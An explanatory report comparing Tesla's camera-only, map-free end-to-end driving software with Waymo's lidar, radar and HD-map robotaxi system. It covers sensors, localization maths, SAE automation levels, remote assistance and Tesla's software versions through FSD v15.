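# Tesla's camera-only, map-free self-driving and its rivals' use of lidar and high-definition maps

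## Two ways to build a self-driving car

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the driving. Developers build such cars in two main ways. Tesla, the American electric-car maker run by Elon Musk, sells cars that perceive the road through cameras alone. A neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, uses the video to drive the car. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis (robotaxis) that use cameras, lidar (laser sensors) and radar, and carry passengers on streets the company has mapped in advance. Most other robotaxi companies, including Zoox, Baidu and Pony.ai, also combine several kinds of sensor.

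Tesla and Waymo disagree about sensors, maps and how to organise the software, so the name often given to their dispute, "cameras versus lidar" (a laser sensor), is too narrow. Their main products also differ, in that only Tesla's requires an attentive human at the wheel. Tesla has run its own robotaxi service since June 2025, but the vast majority of its automated miles still come from customers' cars.

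### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of light, so it is well suited to detecting lane lines, signs and traffic signals, which are made for human eyes. However, a single image does not record distance. A 1.8-metre adult 50 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 0.9-metre child 25 metres away, because the child is half as tall and half as far away.

Software can estimate distance from camera images in two ways. It can triangulate by comparing the views from two cameras a known distance apart, or a neural network can learn from many examples how size, perspective and shading relate to distance. In IEEE Spectrum's 2021 article *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell, said Tesla probably used learned cues because its forward cameras sit too close together to triangulate. In the same article,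 Leaf Jiang, whose start-up sells triangulating cameras, gave the example of an adult and a child, whose different heights can mislead a network that relies on learned cues.

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses reflected from objects. A pulse takes 200 billionths of a second to reach a wall 30 metres away and return. Large numbers of pulses produce a "point cloud", a three-dimensional picture made of measured points. Lidar emits its own light, so it works in the dark, but it cannot distinguish a red signal from a green one. Road spray makes it less effective, and very reflective signs can distort the point cloud. Waymo redesigned its newest lidar partly to reduce both problems (Waymo, 2026).

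Radar measures distance from the echoes of radio waves, which pass through rain, fog and snow much better than light does. It also measures an object's speed directly, from the shift in the echo's frequency. Its picture is coarser than lidar's, although newer "imaging" radars are more detailed. Ultrasonic sensors, the small discs in many bumpers, time pulses of sound and reach only a few metres, which is enough for parking.

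Sensor fusion combines these data into one picture of the surroundings. Waymo's current system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Waymo (2024), and the previous generation had 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. Tesla's driving software has used eight cameras for years, and in October 2025 the company added another in the front bumper.

### HD maps and ordinary maps

Both companies use maps, but of different kinds. An ordinary navigation map shows streets, turns and perhaps speed limits. A high-definition (HD) map is a prebuilt, centimetre-accurate 3D record of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals, which the car loads before it drives. The car can match what its sensors detect against this record to work out its position to within centimetres, a task called localization, even where satellite positioning fails.

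An HD map also reduces what the car has to work out as it drives. Marc Pollefeys, who has worked on camera-based driving at ETH Zurich, told IEEE Spectrum that a car with a map can concentrate on the small part of the scene that differs from the map.

In map-free driving, a car has no HD map and infers lanes and rules from its sensors as it goes, though it may still consult a navigation map. Tesla's cars drive this way. Waymo's cars can also drive on unmapped streets, and the company often tests there, but as of June 2025 it required a 3D map of an area before carrying paying passengers there, according to Contrary Research's *Tesla, Waymo, and the Great Sensor Debate* (2025).

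### One network or several

Driving software has to recognise what is around the car, predict what other road users will do, choose a path and follow it. A developer can give these jobs to separate parts, each passing its result to the next, so that engineers can inspect the intermediate results. Or the developer can train one end-to-end network that turns sensor data directly into a driving path or controls.

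The contrast is less sharp than company statements suggest. Waymo's parts are also neural networks, and Contrary Research describes Waymo's model as trained end to end, like Tesla's. They differ in that Waymo keeps separate networks with intermediate outputs, whereas Tesla has used a single large model since version 12 of its software, in March 2024.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, objects to relying on a single model. He told Axios that even the largest AI models still invent things, and that a car on the road cannot click "refresh" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). His concern is fair, but any neural network can make such errors, including Waymo's. Intermediate outputs give engineers places to look for a mistake but do not prevent one.

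### The three choices side by side

The table lists the three choices for Tesla, Waymo and several companies whose approaches fall between theirs. Mobileye is an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance chips and software, and Wayve is a London start-up that licenses driving software to carmakers. The rows below Waymo's describe the companies' approaches around 2025; the Chinese carmakers in particular change sensors from one model year to the next.

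| Developer | Sensors | HD map | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Cameras | No | One end-to-end network |
| Waymo | Cameras, lidar, radar | Yes | Several linked networks |
| Mobileye (driverless system) | Cameras, lidar, radar | Yes, a lighter one compiled from data that customers' cars send back | Separate parts with explicit safety rules |
| Wayve | Cameras, with radar and lidar on some cars | No | One end-to-end network |
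| XPeng | Cameras and radar; no lidar on new models from late 2024 | No | Largely end-to-end |
| Huawei, Li Auto, Nio | Cameras, radar and, on most models with city driving, lidar | Mostly no | Largely end-to-end, with added safety checks |

The table shows that companies can combine parts of the Tesla and Waymo strategies, although Contrary Research concluded that the two are mutually exclusive. Wayve can put lidar on a car with an end-to-end network and no HD map, and several Chinese carmakers sell the same combination. The choices don't always go together within one company either. Tesla drove with cameras alone for almost three years before it merged its software into one network, and Waymo's researchers have built an experimental model, EMMA, that uses camera images to plan driving without lidar or radar.

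Tesla and Waymo therefore differ in all three ways. If Waymo's cars crash less, the reason may be the lidar, the map, the checks between networks, or Waymo's choice of where and when its cars drive.

Waymo's interpretation of its own record has the same problem. Waymo (2026) wrote that "the data is clear" after more than 200 million miles, and that safe driverless service at scale needs more than cameras. But Waymo drove those miles with the full set of sensors. They are good evidence that the combination works, but they cannot show how the same cars would have done with the lidar switched off.

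### How the split arose

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Google had no cars to sell, and its engineers put an expensive lidar on the roof of each test vehicle, recorded the streets in advance, and had the car compare its lidar readings with the recordings. This approach is workable for a company that plans to run its own fleet, because it buys the sensors only once per taxi and chooses which streets the taxis use.

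Tesla instead started with a feature for cars it was already selling. In October 2014 it began to equip the Model S with one forward camera, a forward radar, twelve ultrasonic sensors and a Mobileye chip for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when Autopilot failed to detect a white trailer against the sky, and within months Mobileye and Tesla ended their partnership. Mobileye complained that Tesla was pushing the technology beyond what was safe. Tesla replied that Mobileye had backed away after learning that Tesla was developing its own vision system.

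For a time Tesla relied more on radar. A September 2016 software release let the radar trigger emergency braking without confirmation from the camera, which Tesla believed would have prevented the Florida crash. The cars it built from October 2016 had eight cameras and kept the radar and ultrasonic sensors.

In May 2021, Tesla stopped installing radar in the Model 3 and Model Y for North America. Two months later, version 9 of its "Full Self-Driving" test software stopped using radar input. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said that a network trained on more than 1.5 petabytes of video clearly outperformed the earlier mix of camera and radar. Tesla dropped radar from the Model S and Model X in 2022, according to a company support notice.

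In October 2022 Tesla announced that it would also remove the ultrasonic sensors, first from the Model 3 and Model Y and then, in 2023, from the Model S and Model X. Electrek (2022) reported that a network would replace them by estimating from video which space around the car is occupied. Cars lost some functions with each removal. Tesla limited automatic steering to 75 mph on cars without radar until May 2022, and the first cars without ultrasonic sensors came without automatic parking. Software later restored most of these functions.

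Weinberger gave IEEE Spectrum a commercial reason for the policy. Cameras are cheap enough for Tesla to put in every car it sells, and those cars then collect data. Waymo's sensors would have been too expensive for that at 2021 prices.

### Who is driving, and why the miles differ

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere). This report uses two of the levels, as described in *Driving Automation Definitions*. At Level 2, "you're driving", and the car helps with both steering and speed. At Level 4, you are not driving, and the car will never need you to take over for safety, but it may be unable to reach every destination. The streets and conditions in which the operator lets it drive are its service area, which engineers call its "operational design domain".

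Tesla's customer product, FSD (Supervised), is Level 2: a human must watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo's taxis are Level 4.

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases a system's level on the role its designers expect the human to play, whatever the human actually does. In an interview with SAE International (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the responsible committee, gave the example of Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free highway system. It is Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong. The level does not measure skill, so a Level 2 system might drive very well while its maker still leaves final responsibility with the person in the driver's seat.

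Crash rates from supervised and driverless miles can't be compared directly, because the supervised rate also depends on how many of the software's mistakes the human catches. If the software makes a mistake that would end in a crash once every *m* miles, and the human catches a share *c* of these mistakes, the car crashes once every *m*/(1 − *c*) miles. Software that errs every 20,000 miles, with a driver who catches 49 mistakes in 50, crashes once in a million miles. So does software that errs every 500,000 miles with a driver who catches only half. Without a driver, the first car would crash 25 times as often as the second.

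Counting the driver's interventions does not settle the matter either, because people also take over when the system has made no error, for example to stop for a rest.

The kinds of miles driven also differ. City driving is harder than motorway driving, and Waymo has driven mostly in dense cities. Only 42 per cent of the miles in Tesla's October 2026 safety report were off the highway, according to a count in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from a critical analyst's newsletter (Motorhead, 2026). Definitions of a crash vary too. Two US senators complained in June 2026 that Tesla compared unlike crash outcomes and compared new cars with the whole American fleet (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

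In a post, Waymo calls the idea of improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver a "false summit". *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) interprets the post as aimed at Tesla. Waymo argues that supervised miles cannot teach a system what it learns once nobody is there to help. Waymo is a competitor, and its claim goes beyond the arithmetic, which shows only that supervised crash rates do not measure the software. Tesla might still learn a good deal from supervised driving.

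### Remote assistance and remote driving

A car with nobody at the wheel may still get help from people elsewhere. In remote assistance, a person advises the car, which continues to drive itself. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates it. Wendling gives the example of a taxi stuck behind a double-parked van, which it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. If a worker sends instructions and the taxi carries out the manoeuvre, it is Level 4. If the worker drives the taxi past the van with a joystick, it is Level 3, which means a human must still be ready to take over.

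In letters to Senator Edward J. Markey, which his office published, Tesla and Waymo described how their remote staff help the cars. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that its staff answer requests from the car, which can reject their advice. It said about 70 of them are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000, which is too few to drive the cars but enough to advise them often. Waymo also has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but at the time of the letter it had never used the tool outside training.

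Tesla wrote in March that its staff may, as a last resort, take direct control of a robotaxi moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Whether the robotaxis still qualify as Level 4 is arguable. If the car has already brought itself to a safe stop, the remote driver is only finishing the trip. But in its letter Tesla describes moving a vehicle "that may be in a compromising position", and a car that needs a human to get it out of danger has not done all that Level 4 requires.

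*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often any of this happens, and no figure is public. Advice alone can also do harm. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information.

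## How a system with lidar and a prebuilt map drives

Waymo maps an area before its cars carry passengers there, so an account of one trip has to start with the map.

### Making and updating the map

Employees first drive sensor-equipped cars by hand down each street of a new area while the lidar records the street's shape in three dimensions, according to Waymo (2020). The company began in Los Angeles with three minivans, which recorded kerbs, fire hydrants, potholes, fences and crosswalks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is mapping L.A. in hopes of someday introducing driverless taxis* (2019).

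A raw recording is a cloud of measured points that includes whatever stood in the street that day. To make a map, Waymo has to pick out the permanent features and label them. Motional, another robotaxi developer that relies on lidar and maps, describes a geometric map, which contains the measured shapes of buildings, kerbs and overpasses, and a semantic map, which contains lanes, road boundaries and traffic lights. Waymo's maps hold both kinds of information, including the heights of kerbs and the exact positions of stop signs, according to the company's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016).

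Waymo also writes local traffic rules into the map. San Francisco has "safety zones" where passengers get on and off buses and streetcars, and drivers there may not pass a stopped bus at more than 10 mph unless otherwise posted. Waymo marks these zones on the map so the car does not have to recognise each one on arrival. It also records which roller shutters cover real driveways, because a car might come out of one.

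People have done much of the labelling. In 2016 Waymo's mapping team sorted the recorded shapes into categories such as driveways, hydrants and junctions. A Waymo job advert written after the company had passed 100 million autonomous miles still describes a team that builds and validates the maps. The work is slow because annotators have to mark road geometry to the centimetre, arrange it into an ordered series of points and then check the result, according to *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a paper about a campus vehicle.

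Waymo uses its taxis to find where its maps have gone out of date. Each car compares its live sensor data with the stored map. When the two differ, the car uploads the data automatically, and Waymo shares the change with its operations centre and the rest of the fleet. Waymo sends out temporary closures as live alerts. For lasting changes, such as a new crosswalk, it updates the stored map, sometimes after a check by an employee.

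A large fleet makes this easier. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the podcast Cheeky Pint that the cars drive over 4 million miles a week. If the mapped streets totaled 20,000 miles (a number chosen only for illustration), a Waymo would pass each point about 200 times a week on average. Quiet streets would get far fewer visits, and the first car to meet any change has no warning of it. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* describes reliably detecting every local change as an open problem.

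### Measuring distance with laser pulses

On a trip, each pulse from the car's lidar travels to an object and back, so the delay of the echo gives the distance:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 million metres a second, so an echo from an object 100 metres away arrives after about 667 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres.

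Waymo's statements imply much finer timing than that. Its February 2026 post on the new hardware mentions centimetre-scale accuracy near pedestrians and opening car doors, which requires timing to within about 0.07 nanoseconds. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) claims "millimeter precision", which would require timing ten times finer. Both statements may be true, because precision is how closely repeated measurements agree, and a sensor's readings can agree closely while all being a centimetre off.

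The lidar also records the direction of each pulse, so it can turn a distance into a position. An echo from 100 metres away and three degrees to the left comes from a point 99.9 metres ahead and 5.2 metres to the side. At long range, the gaps between pulses matter more than the timing. Pulses sent a tenth of a degree apart land 17 centimetres apart at 100 metres and 87 centimetres apart at 500 metres, so a distant pedestrian may return only a few points.

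The car also moves while it scans. At 30 mph it covers 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second, so the software has to correct each point for the car's motion before the points form a consistent picture.

### Finding the car's position

Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres between tall buildings, so Waymo's cars localize by matching the live scan to the map.

The textbook form of this task is a least-squares problem. Let *pᵢ* be the position of a feature as measured from the car, and *mᵢ* the position of the same feature on the map. The software looks for the car position *x* and rotation *R* that make this sum as small as possible:

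Σ ‖*R* *pᵢ* + *x* − *mᵢ*‖²

Each term is the squared distance between a feature's position in the scan and its position on the map. The best *x* and *R* align the scan most closely with the map.

Suppose a car knows it is facing due east and matches three features to its map. "Ahead" then means east and "left" means north, so subtracting a feature's measured position relative to the car from its position on the map gives the car's location.

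| Feature | On the map (metres east, north) | Measured from the car (metres ahead, left) | Implied car position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp post | 112.0, 55.0 | 11.9, 5.1 | 100.1, 49.9 |
| Hydrant | 104.0, 47.0 | 4.0, −3.0 | 100.0, 50.0 |
| Kerb corner | 120.0, 52.0 | 19.8, 1.9 | 100.2, 50.1 |

With the heading fixed, the least-squares position is the average of the three implied positions, 100.1 metres east and 50.0 metres north, where the squared errors add up to 0.04. If a satellite reading had put the car at 101.5 metres east and 48.0 metres north, the squared errors there would add up to about 18. That reading is two metres off to the side, which would put the middle of the car over the line in a lane 3.5 metres wide.

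Heading matters as much as position, since an error of one degree moves a point 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres. If the software also solves for heading in this example, the best fit changes the car's estimated heading by about a tenth of a degree and its estimated position by two centimetres.

Real scans are harder because the scanned points aren't labelled with the objects they came from. A common method pairs each scanned point with the nearest point on the map, calculates the car's position, then repeats both steps from the improved position until it stops changing. The method needs a reasonable first estimate, which satellite readings and motion sensors can supply. It also needs protection against false matches, since pairing the hydrant with a litter bin three metres further east would move the average by a metre. Software therefore usually ignores points that fit badly, such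 as those from a parked van, or gives them less weight.

Waymo says its cars locate themselves by matching live sensor data to custom maps instead of relying on satellite signals alone. It used the same general method in 2016, when it said the matching was accurate to within 10 centimetres. The cars also carry two sets of motion sensors that check each other.

### What the map tells the planning software

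Once the car has located itself on the map, it can use everything the map contains, including features its sensors cannot currently detect. If a lorry hides the junction ahead, the map still shows the lanes, crosswalk and stop line there.

A map also helps the software read traffic signals. A large junction may have several, some only for turning traffic. The map can link each signal to the lane it governs and give its exact position. The software can then look for the right light at a known place in the camera image and read its colour.

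The map also shows which rules apply to other drivers. In an example from Waymo (2020), a car approaches a junction from the side. The sensors measure its speed, and the map shows that it faces a stop sign. If the car is going too fast to stop, the Waymo can react early. This would be harder without the map, because the sign is edge-on to the Waymo or turned away from it. In another case, a Waymo adjusted its speed and path for a vehicle coming the wrong way down a street that the map marked as one-way.

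A prebuilt map also lets a car drive more gently. A car travelling at 45 mph needs about 100 metres to stop at a comfortable rate of 2 metres per second squared. If a bend hides a stop sign until the car is 60 metres away, a car without a map has to brake at 3.3 metres per second squared, which passengers would notice. A car with the sign on its map can start slowing before the bend.

The map cannot show anything that moves, however. Waymo found that walls around rubbish containers in car parks could hide a pedestrian or a rolling shopping trolley, according to Popular Science's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars*. The map can mark these walls but not what is behind them, so the car drives past them slowly.

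### Combining cameras, lidar and radar

In February 2026 Waymo announced that it was starting driverless operation with its sixth-generation hardware. The hardware has 23 sensors (cameras, lidars and radars), down from 40 in the previous generation. Waymo says they have a range of up to 500 metres and overlapping views all around the car.

Waymo attributes the smaller number of cameras to a new 17-megapixel image sensor. It captures about one and a half times as many pixels along each side as an 8-megapixel sensor, so a single camera can cover a wider view in the same detail. Short-range lidars measure distances close to the car, and built-in cleaning systems keep the cameras clear of rain and grime. Microphones can often detect a siren's direction before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

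To combine the data, the software has to work out where each lidar point falls in the camera image. A point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears *f* × *X* ÷ *Z* pixels from the centre of the image, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If *f* is 2,000, a point one metre to the right and 20 metres ahead appears 100 pixels right of centre. The software can then attach the measured distance to that pixel.

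Waymo's system does more than attach distances to pixels. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that each type of sensor has its own encoder, a network that turns raw readings into lists of numbers. A single system estimates the scene from the combined output of all the encoders. The car does not build a separate picture from each sensor and compare them, and it does not switch from cameras to radar in fog.

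Processing camera and lidar data together can detect things that would be missed by making a separate decision from each sensor. Suppose the odds that a pedestrian is standing at some spot are 1 to 20 before any sensor data arrives. A faint camera signal multiplies those odds by five, and a faint lidar signal multiplies them by eight. The camera alone gives odds of 1 to 4 and the lidar alone gives 2 to 5, so a yes-or-no decision based on either one would be no. Together they give odds of 2 to 1 in favour, provided that the two sensors' errors are unrelated.

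Dolgov described a case in San Francisco where a bus had stopped partly across a Waymo's lane, and the car slowed and moved wider for a pedestrian on the far side of the bus. He first suspected noise, since none of the sensors can see through a bus. The engineers found that lidar pulses had passed under the bus and reflected faintly off the pedestrian's moving feet. Waymo chose to publicise this single case, so it shows that such detection is possible but not how often it works.

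Sensors can also correct each other. Waymo's *How we've built the World's Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) describes a camera mistaking a stop sign's reflection in a shop window for a real sign, an error that lidar could help to expose. Radar helped the car recognise that it could drive through steam rising from the street.

### Choosing a path and checking it

The networks run on a computer in the car. According to Dolgov, driving needs nothing from the cloud in real time.

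Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three main parts. The first is a sensor fusion encoder, which combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and quickly produces a list of objects with their properties. The second is a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. It works more slowly and interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it is physically clear, this part can still signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

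Both feed the third part, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists text prompts and the car's recent history among the model's inputs.

Waymo trains the three parts together. When the decoder's choice is poor during training, the error signal passes back through it and adjusts the other two parts as well. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," Dragomir Anguelov, who leads research at Waymo, said in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The model passes learned lists of numbers between the parts, which engineers cannot read directly, along with explicit, readable representations of objects, signs and lanes.

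The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo first trains large "teacher" versions and then trains smaller "student" versions to reproduce their output. Dolgov said that copying human drivers is not enough for driverless operation, so Waymo also trains the driving model in a simulator where traffic reacts to it. A third model, the critic, scores the driving model's performance, and training rewards or penalises it based on the score.

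Before the car follows a proposed path, a separate layer of software checks the path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo (2026) describes this layer as a "hard backstop" that can stop a dangerous plan. Waymo also calls the layer AI-based, so it is more than a simple list of rules.

The check adds less safety if it fails in the same situations as the model. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous path once in a million miles, and the checker misses one such path in a hundred. If their failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 100 million miles. But suppose one in ten of the dangerous paths arises because the fusion encoder missed an object, and the checker relies on a list of objects from the same encoder. The checker misses all of those paths, and a dangerous path gets through about every nine million miles.

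Waymo's checker appears to share at least some information with the model, because the world decoder produces signals for the validation step. Waymo also describes backup collision-avoidance systems that can brake if the main system does not respond, and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the first one fails.

### When the road differs from the map

A live scan never matches the map completely. According to an older Robohub article, the street always contains cars and people that the map leaves out. Any self-driving car therefore has to detect and avoid things that are not on its map.

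Roadworks are harder because they change the lanes. Waymo's cars look for signs of construction, such as orange cones and workers in vests, then merge around the closed lane or choose another route. Waymo (2026) describes the map as one input alongside the sensors, so a car should still obey a temporary stop sign that is missing from the map.

Whether the network overrules a faulty map depends on its training. A network that has always received accurate maps may learn to copy them. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (2025), a research paper on networks that infer maps while driving, warns that many such systems assume a complete and correct prior map and may perform much worse without one. Its remedy is to train the network under three conditions: with no prior information, with the network's own earlier predictions, and with those predictions plus a stored map. Waymo's posts do not explain how the company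 trains its model to overrule a faulty map.

Some map errors are more dangerous than others. If workers remove a stop sign that is still on the map, the car may stop for no reason. If the map shows a clear lane where there is now an obstacle, the car depends entirely on its sensors and planning. Slashdot noted that Waymo recalled both software and mapping after a robotaxi hit a telephone pole.

Roadworks can also leave a car stuck even with remote help. In an older incident, a Waymo got stuck at a row of construction cones while a remote worker watched and talked to the passenger. Brad Ideas' blog post *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation* argues that the worker should have been able to solve the problem, and suggests that the difficulty was understanding a new lane layout without a clear view of it. Waymo (2023) later wrote that its cars now resolved the "vast majority"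 of such stops without assistance, but gave no number.

### Streets without a map

Contrary Research reported that Waymo's cars can drive on unmapped streets, and Waymo's description of its model makes this plausible. The model's world decoder produces high-definition maps from the data it receives, which suggests that the model can infer lanes and other road features as it drives. This fits the argument in Brad Ideas' *Many different approaches to Robocar Mapping* that software good enough to drive without a map is also good enough to make one. But the reverse may not be true, and Waymo does not say how well its cars would drive with only the maps the model produces.

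EMMA, Waymo's experimental camera-only model, also has no HD map. It receives only ordinary directions, which one of its researchers compared to Google Maps (AI Engineer, 2025). Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that EMMA drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions but falls orders of magnitude short of what a car needs to drive without a human.

Waymo still maps an area first partly because the map speeds up safety testing, which must be complete before the first passenger gets in. Its driverless miles therefore come from mapped areas, so its crash record cannot show how safely the same cars would drive elsewhere. Regulators also limit where Waymo may operate. A Waymo filing with California's utilities regulator shows the boundary of its service area around San Francisco, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles enlarged in November 2025.

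A new city requires more than a map. Waymo wrote in *Cities, freeways, airports* (2022) that it designs its software to generalise from place to place, and had tested it in 13 states. But Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that Waymo could not simply use its San Francisco driving system in London. Computers adapt easily to driving on the left, he said, but the company still had to collect local data, adjust the system to different signs and validate the result.

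## How Tesla's camera-only system drives

As it drives, a Tesla has to work out from video how far away things are and where the lanes run, whereas Waymo's cars measure distances largely with lidar and locate lanes partly from a stored map.

### Estimating distance from images

The simplest method is triangulation. Two cameras side by side record the same object at slightly different places in their images, and the shift between the images shrinks as the object gets further away. If the cameras sit *B* metres apart, each has a focal length of *f* pixels, and the object shifts by *d* pixels, then:

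distance = *f* × *B* ÷ *d*

Software never measures the shift perfectly. If it is wrong by a small amount, *e* pixels, the error in the distance is roughly:

distance² × *e* ÷ (*f* × *B*)

With cameras 15 centimetres apart, a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an error of half a pixel, an object 50 metres away shifts by 6 pixels between the images, and its estimated distance could be wrong by about 4 metres. At 100 metres the shift is 3 pixels and the error is about 17 metres, the length of an articulated lorry. Doubling the distance quadruples the error, whereas a lidar's error stays within centimetres over the same range.

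A moving car can also judge distance from how objects shift in the image as it drives. Suppose a lamp post stands 50 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side, so it appears 80 pixels from the centre of the image. After the car has driven 10 metres, the post appears 100 pixels from the centre. The car measures how far it has moved, so the software can calculate the original distance as 100 × 10 ÷ 20, or 50 metres. A half-pixel error matters less here because the shift is 20 pixels instead of 6.

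Size and context also help the software estimate distance. If it recognises an adult and its estimate of the person's height is uncertain by 10 per cent, its distance estimate is uncertain by 10 per cent too. The point where the person's feet touch the road gives another estimate. On a flat road, the triangulation formula applies with the camera's height in place of the gap between cameras. A camera mounted 1.4 metres up has a height nine times the gap used above.

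| Cue | Error at 50 m | Error at 100 m | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras 15 cm apart | 4.2 m | 16.7 m | Distant objects |
| Car moves 10 m past an object 2 m to the side | 1.3 m | 11.3 m | The object is moving, or lies straight ahead |
| Known height, uncertain by 10 per cent | 5 m | 10 m | Children, unusual objects |
| Contact with a flat road, camera 1.4 m up | 0.4 m | 1.8 m | Hills, or a car that pitches as it brakes |

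The last row looks best, but its estimate at 100 metres changes by about 12 metres if the car's nose dips by a tenth of a degree and the software does not correct for it.

A network trained on many examples can do better than any one of these calculations because it can combine all the cues and learn when each is reliable. If the errors in the first three rows were independent, the best weighted average at 100 metres would be off by about 7 metres. That is not an estimate of Tesla's accuracy, because the network does not calculate the cues separately and their errors are partly shared. But it shows why the triangulation formula alone overstates cameras' distance error.

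The car can sometimes judge when to brake without knowing its distance from the vehicle ahead, by dividing the width of that vehicle's image by the rate at which the image is widening. A car 1.8 metres wide and 50 metres ahead appears 72 pixels wide. If the gap is closing at 20 metres a second, the image widens by about 29 pixels a second, and 72 ÷ 29 gives about 2.5 seconds to impact.

### The occupancy and lane networks of 2022

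Tesla described its software in unusual detail at its AI Day event in September 2022. It has since replaced that design, but two of the networks it presented show what a car without lidar or an HD map has to work out.

The first was the occupancy network. Earlier software mainly recognised known types of object and drew boxes around them, which works badly for an overturned trailer or a fallen tree. The occupancy network divided the space around the car into small cells and estimated the probability that each was filled, and how its contents were moving. It extracted visual features from each of the eight cameras' images. For each position in space, it combined the relevant features from all the cameras with features from earlier moments, shifted to allow for the car's motion. The earlier features helped it keep track of things that had just passed behind a van. Tesla said the network ran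 about every 10 milliseconds.

The occupancy network did not have to classify an object for the car to avoid it. But it had to learn from examples what occupied space looks like, and errors in estimating distance could put an obstacle in the wrong cells. A lidar receives a reflection from a solid object whether or not the training data included anything like it.

The second network identified the lanes. Junctions are difficult because many have no painted lines in the middle, and a lane may split or join another. Tesla borrowed the method of language models, which write a sentence one word at a time. The lane network placed one point at a time, labelled it as a start, a continuation, a fork or a merge, and joined it to the previous point with a curve. This produced a graph of which lane leads to which. A separate planning program used the graph and the occupancy results to compare possible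 paths.

Tesla did not use these networks on motorways at first. Its older motorway software included several networks that used only one camera and one frame at a time, according to release notes quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD Beta V11 partial release notes confirm single stack rollout*. Version 11 of FSD Beta replaced that older software with the software that already drove on city streets.

### From separate networks to one

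With version 12, Tesla trained a single network to drive from video. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024), this end-to-end network for city streets learned from millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written C++ code. Tesla extended the approach to motorways only at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025), so for about half a year its cars used the new network on city streets and older software on motorways.

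Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, gave the reasons in an October 2025 talk at the International Conference on Computer Vision. One example was a large puddle on a two-way road. A driver may steer round it through the oncoming lane if nobody is coming, but engineers would struggle to write down how to weigh the puddle against briefly driving in the wrong lane. A network can learn the trade-off from human drivers. He also compared chickens about to cross the road with geese standing still. If one network passes only a list of birds and positions to the next, the difference in the birds' intentions may be lost.

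Elluswamy also said the network receives 30 seconds of video from seven cameras, at 36 frames a second and 5 million pixels a frame, along with sound, the car's own motion, and navigation data. Cutting each frame into patches of 5 by 5 pixels would produce about 1.5 billion patches from the video alone (7 × 36 × 30 × 200,000). The network outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. Most of the input is irrelevant at any moment, so the network has to learn which small part matters without picking up false correlations.

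Tesla's design still produces some readable intermediate results, as Waymo's does. Elluswamy said the same network can also output occupied space, other road users, traffic signals and explanations in words, which engineers can use to look for the cause of a mistake. He did not describe an equivalent of Waymo's separate layer that checks each path.

Tesla's 2026 releases mostly enlarged and retrained this design. Version 14.3.7 improved how the network's vision encoder handles low visibility and three-dimensional shape, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026). Tesla also rewrote the software that runs the network on the car's chip, and said this made reactions 20 per cent faster. If the reaction time fell from 0.20 to 0.16 seconds (illustrative figures), a car at 70 mph would start braking 1.25 metres sooner.

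### Version 15

In April 2026, Elon Musk said version 15 would use a model about ten times larger, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026). He called the version a "complete overhaul of the software architecture" on an earnings call quoted in TeslaMagz's *Tesla links FSD v15 on AI4 to push for unsupervised driving*.

Tesla began sending version 15 to customers on 21 November 2026 and planned a wider release for December. Schock (2026), in *Tesla FSD v15 startet*, reported that version 15 went first to recent Model Ys in the United States and Canada. The release notes quoted by Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, describe an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network".

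The main change is a new vision encoder that Tesla trained on millions of internet videos and also uses in its robotaxis and its Optimus humanoid robot. Internet videos can teach an encoder what things look like and how they move, but they don't record anyone's steering, so the system still has to learn to drive from the fleet's own recordings. The internet videos probably help most with rare objects, which even a large fleet seldom films.

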